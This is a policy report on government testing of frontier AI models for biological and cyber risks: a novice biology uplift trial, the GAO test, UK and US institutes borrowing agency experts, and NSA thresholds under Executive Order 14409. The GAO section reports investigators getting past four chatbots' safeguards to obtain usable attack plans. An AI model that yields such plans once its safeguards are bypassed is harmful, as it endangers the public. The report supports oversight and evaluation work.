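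Researchers can learn a lot about biological uplift without secret knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet.

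The tasks represented the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received a stocked laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Because the work was harmless, the researchers could measure success directly, for instance by counting living cells, instead of having experts guess whether a plan would have worked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

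Only four people in the model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, too few to tell whether the models helped. The result is compatible with the models having multiplied the success rate by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group would succeed.

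There were some signs that the models helped. In growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The model group also got further through almost every stage. But the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

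These results are much less striking than AISI's finding about written protocols. The studies used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A model may well be able to help a beginner write a good plan before it can help her carry it out.

The trial can't show how much a model would help a skilled attacker. A trained virologist could spot a wrong sequence, ask a better question and use the rest of the answer. The trial also can't show how much models released in 2026 would help anyone. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They had also left out two of an attacker's hardest problems, obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

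The published design does not appear to depend on classified information, though national security experts sat on the board that advised on the trial and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board. The researchers said that funders had no authority over the design.

### Grading the chatbots' attack plans

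The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a test on 18 November 2026 that covered bombs and attacks on the electrical grid, not chemical or biological weapons. As in tests for those weapons, the GAO had to grade plans that nobody could safely carry out.

The GAO's own investigators ran the test in spring 2026 without telling the chatbots' developers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, they chose the two scenarios with the GAO's internal experts and randomly assigned two of four chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) to each. All four chatbots' safeguards interrupted the work by refusing requests, deleting information or suspending accounts. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that the investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information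 from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

Some of the grading required a specialist. Kevin Walsh, the GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, took a bomb recipe to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Other checks required only a site visit, which showed investigators that one plan had roads in the wrong place and another left out high walls, according to an AP report carried by WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

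Walsh told Cybernews that the two chatbots that designed bombs were "free of hallucinations", but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported that one proposed attack date did not match a scheduled event. That error was probably in a bomb plan, since both bomb plans gave exact dates and, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, only two plans did. A bomb technician could easily approve the device and never check the date, so specialist approval of the hardest part of a plan is a poor substitute for checking the rest.

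The GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it didn't test every instruction or compare the chatbots with other sources. Anthropic objected that the GAO couldn't measure uplift without such a comparison. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from what investigators had added. The objection is serious because the investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. People who know what a workable plan needs can fill a gap without noticing. A Dstl chemist who questioned a model about nerve agents would be even more likely to do this, because each follow-up question could contain a hint no novice would think of. She might be more useful marking transcripts of other people's conversations.

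The GAO also withheld its prompts so that others could not copy them. Anthropic asked for any further detail the GAO could share, in order to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

### How much of the work needs cleared scientists

University and contract biologists could probably do most of the biological testing. They can write questions, take the tests to set a baseline, mark protocols and run experiments with harmless substitutes. The techniques in the Hong trial are routine in civilian laboratories, and someone who uses them every day may judge them better than a defence scientist who does not.

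The case for defence scientists is stronger for chemical weapons, and for the later stages of turning any dangerous agent into a weapon, because few civilians have relevant experience. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments make small quantities of chemical agents to develop protection against them, so a defence laboratory may be able to settle questions by experiment that most academics could only debate. Porton Down also worked on weapons until the 1950s, and its scientists may know from old records or current intelligence which methods fail.

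Suppose a model repeats a published method that looks sound to an academic but that a weapons programme tried and abandoned. University graders would mark the answer as dangerous, and the government might spend money guarding against the wrong thing. The graders could also make the opposite and worse mistake of dismissing an odd suggestion that a weapons programme had found to work.

Security clearance doesn't give a scientist practical experience of weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) requires its new biology researcher to pass Developed Vetting, one of Britain's highest levels of clearance, but candidates don't need to have it already. A university virologist who had lived in Britain for long enough, normally about ten years, could therefore join and learn what the government knows about a particular threat. AISI would still need somebody from a place like Dstl for practical experience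 of weapons.

Expert judgement of either kind may become less reliable as models improve. On AISI's troubleshooting questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, the best models already score almost 90 per cent higher than human experts, so an expert who disagrees with such a model may be wrong. Testers will then have to rely more on experiments, which makes access to a suitable laboratory more important, whether it belongs to Dstl, a university or a contractor.

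The government could measure what Dstl adds by asking Dstl scientists and university specialists to mark the same hundred answers separately. If they agreed on 95, AISI could leave most of the marking to the university specialists and pay Dstl to mark only answers like the other five. But the list of disagreements would probably have to be classified, because it would show what Dstl knows.

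## Lending experts to a civilian testing institute

In an arrangement like that, Dstl's scientists would spend a few days marking answers, and AISI would get the model from its developer, run the test and report the result. In most of Britain's known testing, a civilian institute deals with the developers, while the security agencies lend it people, knowledge of threats and sometimes secure rooms. The United States organised most of its known testing the same way until Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a larger part in June 2026.

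Lending makes sense partly because the specialists are most useful when they keep their usual jobs. An intrusion expert who moved to the institute permanently would have little to do between tests and would gradually lose touch with current attacks. Lending also means the agency does not have to hire engineers who know how to get a model to perform at its best.

Developers may also be more willing to give an unreleased model to a civilian body than to an agency that breaks into computers. OpenAI has discussed with US officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This is only weak evidence for the arrangement, since a company might like CAISI simply because CAISI cannot delay a release.

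### How the British institute began

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived that June, the science department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced models. Eleven weeks later, the team's members had more than 50 years of such experience combined, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several research non-profits.

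Senior security officials sat on the taskforce's advisory board, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, as well as the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. For practical work on cyber risks, however, the taskforce announced a partnership with Trail of Bits, a private security firm. The taskforce's report did not mention any agency staff among the testers.

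In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the tests require "very sensitive knowledge". It said the institute would draw on specialists in defence and national security. The institute would not act as a regulator, declare any model safe or be responsible for release decisions. It also had no power to demand access to a model. Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and ministers said they would seek the same for the institute.

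AISI reported having just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and by 2026 it had more than 100. When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he told Parliament that it would work with Dstl, the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

### What the British agencies contribute

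The clearest case of a move from an agency to the institute is that of Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, who became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Much less is public about more junior staff. The institute's founding paper includes thanks to companies and civil society groups for offering to second people, and two founders of a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had already joined the taskforce on secondment. An agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 made staff exchanges possible, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. But the official announcements of the partnership with the NCSC and Dstl do not give the number of people on loan in either direction.

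GCHQ has good reasons not to disclose where its staff work, but publishing the total number of staff lent to the institute would reveal little. Without that total, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies lend twenty people full-time or one person one day a week.

The NCSC's part is better documented than Dstl's. Besides helping with AISI's harder cyber ranges, it worked with the institute in 2025 on how researchers should report ways around a model's safeguards, according to AISI. The two bodies examined how far software companies' long-established procedures for receiving reports of security flaws would work for AI. In 2026 they wrote jointly about how defenders could use AI to strengthen their systems, investigate threats and respond faster, as described in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The NCSC has far more experience than AISI of writing advice for defenders.

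Specialists from the two bodies also worked together in the government's pilot to find flaws in its own public code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science department, ran weekly in-person sessions for nine government organisations. In a month, the teams identified 407 possible weaknesses and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding. That figure excludes the specialists' time, which probably cost far more. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses.

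The pilot was an easy case for cooperation because the code was already public, so the teams could give it to AI companies' models with little further review. The Centre plans a second phase that will include private code. Departments will then have to decide which code to share with an outside company's model, and AISI and the NCSC may find it harder to work together.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) began in November 2024 as a partnership between government, universities and industry. Its members include the intelligence agencies, two government departments, Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Plexal, an innovation company and fellow member. LASR studies how to protect AI systems from attackers who want to steal data from them or make them misbehave. This work overlaps with AISI's tests of safeguards but not with its tests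 of models' hacking ability. LASR could still help AISI by letting agency staff and academics learn each other's methods before a test.

In late 2026 AISI was still a civilian research body within the science department. It appears to have benefited from this position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their mid-2026 models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Transformer also judged that AISI had more influence across government, partly because of its work with the NCSC. But AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so the comparison cannot show how much of AISI's success comes from the agencies.

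### The American taskforce and agreements

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, created a formal body for lending experts, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, and became its chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and included the NSA, the Pentagon's chief AI office, CISA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

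By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in TRAINS, which covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members agreed to lend expertise, equipment and other resources, develop new tests together and hold joint red-teaming exercises.

The agencies also benefit from lending experts. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed three goals for TRAINS, including passing findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. An agency that lends two people to a test may therefore learn what a new model can do months before the public does. This gives agencies a strong reason to take part, although a developer might worry about what an intelligence agency would do with the information.

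CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

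The number of evaluations doesn't measure how much the agencies helped. NIST wrote only that evaluators from across government "may participate" and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, so NSA staff could have joined all 40 tests or only two.

NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means only that a developer has accepted the possibility of such testing. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* made the stronger claim that the models "will be tested" there.

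Borrowing a secure room is also different from borrowing an expert. Cleared CAISI staff could work in an NSA building without any help from the NSA's hackers, and an NSA hacker could give useful advice in an ordinary office. The published record supports some of these loans much better than others:

| Arrangement | Agency staff | Agency premises |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, 2023 | Senior officials on the advisory board | None mentioned |
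| UK AISI and the NCSC | Specialists help with ranges, guidance and the code pilot | None mentioned |
| UK AISI and Dstl | Partnership announced, but its tasks are not public | None mentioned |
| TRAINS | Members lend experts and hold joint exercises | Members lend equipment, but the locations are not public |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Evaluators from other agencies may take part | Developers accept classified testing |

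CAISI has also looked outside government for expertise. It has research agreements with RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among others. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark developed through its partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI also turned to a company even though chemistry is one of the fields where government specialists should have most to offer. A company can publish a benchmark for any agency to use, which a defence laboratory might be unable to do.

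These outside partners partly make up for CAISI's small budget. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Borrowed staff are especially valuable to such a small organisation, but it also has fewer people to brief and supervise them and turn their advice into tests.

Both institutes still need people with company experience, despite the agencies' help. AISI's leaders still include former company staff, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government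 test AI models*, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Someone on loan from the NSA would not have had those ties but might also have lacked Burns's knowledge of the models.

CAISI's position had weakened by late 2026. The White House had told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements and stop publishing its assessments. In November it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). CAISI was still civilian, but officials outside the Commerce Department had gained much more say over its work.

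### One test from start to finish

A single test makes the weaknesses of lending easier to see. Suppose a company offers the institute a model today and plans to release it in four weeks. Two intrusion specialists from a security agency are due to help with the testing.

The company first has to give the institute access. It will often provide a version with fewer safeguards, and under CAISI's agreements it waives the terms of service that would forbid testers to attack the model. Neither AISI nor CAISI can legally demand any of this. The company could refuse, allow only two days for testing, or hand over an early version and then keep training it. All five leading American developers take part, perhaps because they get free expert testing and would rather hear about a problem before release. But a company that expected a bad result would have the least reason to cooperate.

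Agency staff cannot solve the problem of access, because they also need the model to test it. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, but it may have to wait for their public release. Only a law could guarantee access before release, and it would need to specify which version the company must provide and for how long.

The institute then plans the test with the two specialists. It can ask an agency for people but cannot order them to stay. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers in the second week, the NCSC may well need its specialists back. CAISI has the same difficulty with CISA, because it chairs TRAINS but does not employ the other members' staff.

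The institute's testing and the agency's own work are also likely to become urgent at the same time. A model that is unusually good at hacking needs careful testing, and similar models may already be helping criminals cause incidents that the agency has to handle. The institute can reduce the risk of experts being unavailable by asking for help early, since a cyber range or a marking scheme remains useful after its designer has left. It will still need some help at the end, because experts can interpret surprising transcripts only after the model has produced them. A fixed one-year secondment would be safer for the institute, but the agency would have to manage without that specialist.

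Most of the test can take place on the institute's own computers, but a specialist who wants to try a task based on a secret intrusion method needs a classified room. If the institute's best engineer is still waiting for clearance, he cannot join her, and the model may do worse than it would have with his help. The low score may then wrongly reassure officials.

If the model instead completes the secret task, the specialist may be unable to tell most of the institute's staff what it did. Her agency might let her say only that the model can carry out a technique of serious concern. The institute would then have to choose between leaving out an important result and publishing a conclusion that its staff could not check.

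A separate classified report from the agency would probably be the least bad solution. Ministers would know which judgements came from the institute and which from the agency, and the institute would not have to endorse evidence it had not seen. Someone with access to both reports would still need to compare them. Otherwise the institute might call the model a modest improvement while the agency called it a serious threat, and neither would know why the other disagreed.

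The developer also needs the results in time to act on them. CAISI's agreements provide for sharing them confidentially so that companies can improve their safeguards. For the secret task, the agency might ask the company to block requests about a particular kind of equipment without explaining why. The company would have to trust the agency, and its engineers could not check whether their fix had worked. The agency would have to rerun the task, possibly after its specialists had returned to their usual jobs.

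Finally, the institute briefs people who can act on its findings. In Britain the route is fairly direct, because AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The UK government says AISI also shares its findings with companies, national security partners and foreign governments. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, ministers sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, wrote separately to the Financial Times, urging organisations to improve their security. Computer Weekly reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, cited both AISI's expertise and the NCSC's practical guidance.

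The American route was much less reliable in 2026. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer reported that the decision resulted from a struggle between several presidential advisers and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations appeared to have had little influence. More help from the NSA might have improved those evaluations, but officials could still have ignored them.

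## Tests run by the NSA under the order of June 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps build the test, and its director decides what counts as a worrying result. This is a much larger role than lending a civilian institute two hackers for a month. CAISI, the civilian centre, has only an advisory role, through its parent body, NIST.

### The memorandum of October 2024

The NSA's testing role began before the order. President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the NSA AI Security Center 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid, systematic and classified tests of AI models. The tests had to cover models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats, and how far a misused model could speed up offensive operations. The Center had to coordinate with the civilian institute, which remained the government's main contact for developers. The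 memorandum did not set a pass mark or ask the NSA to make decisions about particular models.

The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office. Whether the Center met the deadline does not appear to be public.

It is also unclear whether Biden's memorandum is still in force. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the memorandum was a separate document. In June 2026 Trump issued his own national security memorandum on AI, mainly about adopting models faster, and the Service's summary of it does not mention Biden's. This matters less now, because the NSA can rely on Executive Order 14409 for authority to build classified cyber tests.

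### Who sets the standard

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the new system. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists them as the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security through CISA's director. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The three departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

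Their main task was to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. The order gives none of them a veto. It required consultation with NIST's director on the design of the process, but not on the determination.

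The wording leaves it unclear whether the director judges each model or only sets the threshold for others to apply. The phrase "such a determination" comes straight after a reference to determining the threshold, so it could mean only that. Most readers have taken it more broadly. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, wrote that the director makes the final decision on each model, and Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* described his role in the same way. The difference may be small in practice, since whoever controls a secret threshold has most of the power over the result.

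The order does not specify the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear who would do the technical work of building the benchmark and with what resources. The order provides no new money, so the agencies have to pay for the work from their existing budgets.

### What the order offers developers

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the companies. A developer can use it to ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The period ends when those partners get the model, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company that allowed two days would also be within the order's terms.

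The 30-day period applies to covered models, but the NSA can hardly find out whether a model is covered without testing it first, and the order sets no time limit for that earlier test. The order requires protection for the developer's secrets, including safeguards against theft by insiders and limits on how officials use the model. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised its clients that the details were left for negotiation and suggested that they read the terms closely before joining.

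The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The group might resemble Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began two months before the order. According to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), its members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The order also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate, so covered status is both a warning about a model and a reason to give it to defenders early.

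Choosing partners requires different knowledge from testing the model. An NSA specialist may be able to judge how good an exploit is without knowing which community bank could use the warning. Early access is also commercially valuable, and Ropes & Gray warned that the choice of partners could affect competition.

Section 3 ends with a rule that it cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order does not require a developer to delay or change a covered model. However, this rule applies only to section 3, so the government keeps any powers it has under other laws, such as export controls. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has little recourse under the order, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

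### From informal requests to a framework

Officials began intervening in releases before the framework existed. In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) lists a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order. The government had published no criteria or timetable for these interventions.

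Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but he did not describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a company may change a product to satisfy officials who have no formal power to approve it, particularly when a competitor has just had its models shut down.

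Semafor's *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which cited Politico, the companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. If the exemption covers users outside the companies, some of them could use a version of a model before the NSA has tested it.

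The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and told them that they would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). This could reduce outside scrutiny. It could also reduce participation, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that companies that officials had not briefed might know too little to opt in. Campus Technology reported that the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, so the framework was not yet ready to use.

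Officials also told the major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models.

### Kosiba's remarks and the review of Astra

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." He said many conversations were under way with companies at the frontier, but he did not name the companies, say which models the NSA was using, or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

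Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or use it to look for weaknesses in classified networks. It could do all of these without measuring the model's capabilities. Kosiba's remarks are therefore good evidence that the NSA wants the models, but much weaker evidence that it had begun to evaluate them under the order.

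The best public evidence of a review came a week later and concerned OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra before release and called the voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The article did not name the agency that tested the model or give the review's length or result. Altman spoke of the importance of working with "the safety institutes", which may mean that CAISI took part. OpenAI had rated Astra's cyber capability "critical" on its own scale, but that rating does not show whether Astra met the NSA's threshold.

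The dates leave some doubt about how much of the new process Astra went through. OpenAI began its rollout on 3 September, exactly 30 days after officials showed companies the finished framework, so a full 30-day review under its terms would have had to start the day companies saw it. The review may have been shorter, or officials may have begun it under the summer's informal arrangements. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review was voluntary and explicitly not a preclearance requirement, so OpenAI could have released Astra without it.

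By early December, neither the government nor any developer appears to have announced that a model was covered. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes the agencies' December statement on cryptography but does not mention covered models. The agencies could have assessed the companies' discoveries without running the benchmark.

The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that no model has qualified, because the order doesn't require the NSA to publish its decisions. A company might also not want to publicize that its product had crossed a secret threshold for hacking ability.

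### How chance affects a threshold

A test can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold by luck. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the NSA's benchmark had 100 independent tasks and the director treated any model that solved at least 60 as covered. The real threshold is classified, and the NSA may not use a single score.

The 100 tasks would be a sample of the hacking jobs that officials care about, and a different 100 would give a somewhat different score. If a model could solve 60 per cent of all such jobs, chance would typically shift its score by about 5 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100)). Any score from about 50 to 70 per cent would be unsurprising.

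A slightly weaker model, able to solve 55 per cent of such jobs, would still reach the threshold about 18 per cent of the time. A model able to solve 65 per cent would miss it about one time in eight. If two companies each submitted a model able to solve exactly 60 per cent, the NSA would give them different answers about half the time.

This assumes the tasks are independent, and they might not be. Suppose the 100 tasks fell into ten groups of ten, and a model that could solve one task in a group could solve them all. The test would then provide only as much information as ten independent tasks, and the standard error would be about 15 points.

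The NSA could reduce the error by adding tasks or by running the same ones again. How much repetition helps depends on the model. Suppose a model always solves 40 per cent of tasks, never solves 20 per cent, and solves the remaining 40 per cent half the time. Its average is 60 per cent, and repeated runs reduce only the random error from the last group.

| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 4.9 points |
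| 100 tasks, ten runs each | 3.9 points |
| 400 tasks, one run each | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1.5 points |

A thousand runs are therefore much more informative when they cover a thousand different tasks than when they repeat 100 tasks ten times each. But specialists would have to write the additional 900 tasks, while repetition mostly takes computing time, so an agency short of intrusion experts would be tempted to repeat the tasks it already had.

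Neither method corrects for poor elicitation. Suppose the NSA's first setup gets the model to solve 52 per cent of tasks, and better agent software would have raised that to 66 per cent. Running a thousand tasks with the first setup would only make the agency more confident that the model was below the threshold. The agency would need engineers who could improve the setup, and the order does nothing to ensure that it has them.

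The score also depends on how the NSA counts successes. If it counted a task as solved when at least one of ten attempts succeeded, the model in the table would solve nearly all the tasks it normally solves half the time, and its score would rise from 60 to about 80 per cent. The higher score may be the better guide to the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

A sensible director would look again at any model that scored between 50 and 70, and might treat it as covered in the meantime. Some of these models would really be below the threshold, but covering them by mistake does fairly little harm under the order, since developers give access voluntarily and for no more than 30 days. If the director wrongly clears a model, hospitals and banks may lose their head start on attackers. Wrongly covering a model would do more harm if the government began to attach export controls or other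 penalties to covered status.

### The case for one judge

The main advantage of giving the decision to one expert agency is consistency, because the NSA gives every company's model the same tasks and pass mark. It can also use its secret knowledge to write the tasks and interpret the results. A committee with equal votes for the NSA, CISA and NIST might spend much of a 30-day window arguing about what the results meant. With one director in charge, Congress knows whom to question if the decision turns out badly.

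The same arrangement makes errors harder to catch, because no other team has to test the model. If NSA staff get less out of a model than it can do, nobody may notice. One fairly cheap remedy would be for CAISI to test the same model separately on unclassified tasks. If CAISI got much better performance than the NSA on similar work, the NSA would know to check its setup. The order allows this but doesn't require it.

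The 30-day window is long enough to run an existing test. Even on Zero Energy, the hardest British range, a typical run by the newest model took less than a day, and testers can run many copies at once. But a range like that takes months to build, so the NSA needs a benchmark that is ready before the model arrives and still hard enough to be useful. If a classified benchmark aged as quickly as Zero Energy did, nearly every new model would be covered, and the label would no longer help officials decide which ones needed attention.

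### What the order leaves out

Participation is legally voluntary, but large American developers have strong reasons to cooperate. The government buys their products, funds research and can restrict exports, as Campus Technology noted, and the shutdown of Anthropic's models showed how a dispute could harm a developer. This pressure is weaker on a small company with no federal contracts. It may be weaker still on foreign developers, whose own governments might object to their giving models to an American signals-intelligence agency, as Ropes & Gray pointed out.

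A company can also stay out by accident because it doesn't know the threshold. De Mooy suggested combining secret tests with a public screen, such as a published level of computing power or capability above which a developer should expect a review. Export-control rules have long worked in a similar way. The government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. A rough public screen would lead to reviews of some harmless models, but an attacker would learn very little from it about the NSA's tasks.

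Covered status depends only on cyber capability. A model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. CAISI can still test for chemical and biological risks under its own agreements, but those tests do not lead to a decision by a named official or to early access for trusted partners, so a hospital might get advance warning of a model's hacking ability but not of its biological knowledge.

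The framework provides for pre-release tests only of closed models, and the exclusion of open-weight models is probably its most serious gap. If a company finds a problem in a closed model after release, it can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more useful for open-weight models.

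The NSA can still download an open-weight model on the day it is released and run the same benchmark, but by then attackers can download it too. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, would be unlikely to send its next model to the NSA early under any rules. The exclusion of open-weight models most affects American developers, who might well have agreed to submit theirs early. Meta and Nvidia both release such models and had representatives at the August meetings on the framework.

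### The Super Intelligence Force

The testing arrangements may change again in 2027. On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cited a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

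Clayton's appointment gives those agencies more influence in the White House, but unless Trump amends the order, the NSA's director still decides whether a model is covered. Press accounts of the Force's membership list Pete Hegseth, who heads the department that includes the NSA, but not the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd.

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, but it could be later if the period began only when Trump formally established the Force. On 8 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported a White House statement that he had done so.

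The reported charter covers some of the order's gaps. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will look at biosecurity as well as cyber risks, and its report must address standards for advanced models. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would give the NSA information it now gets only if a company volunteers it, but not a model to test before release. Congress would probably have to pass a law for that. The Congressional Research Service described one discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set out security testing for frontier models.

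## Secure computers and access to the models

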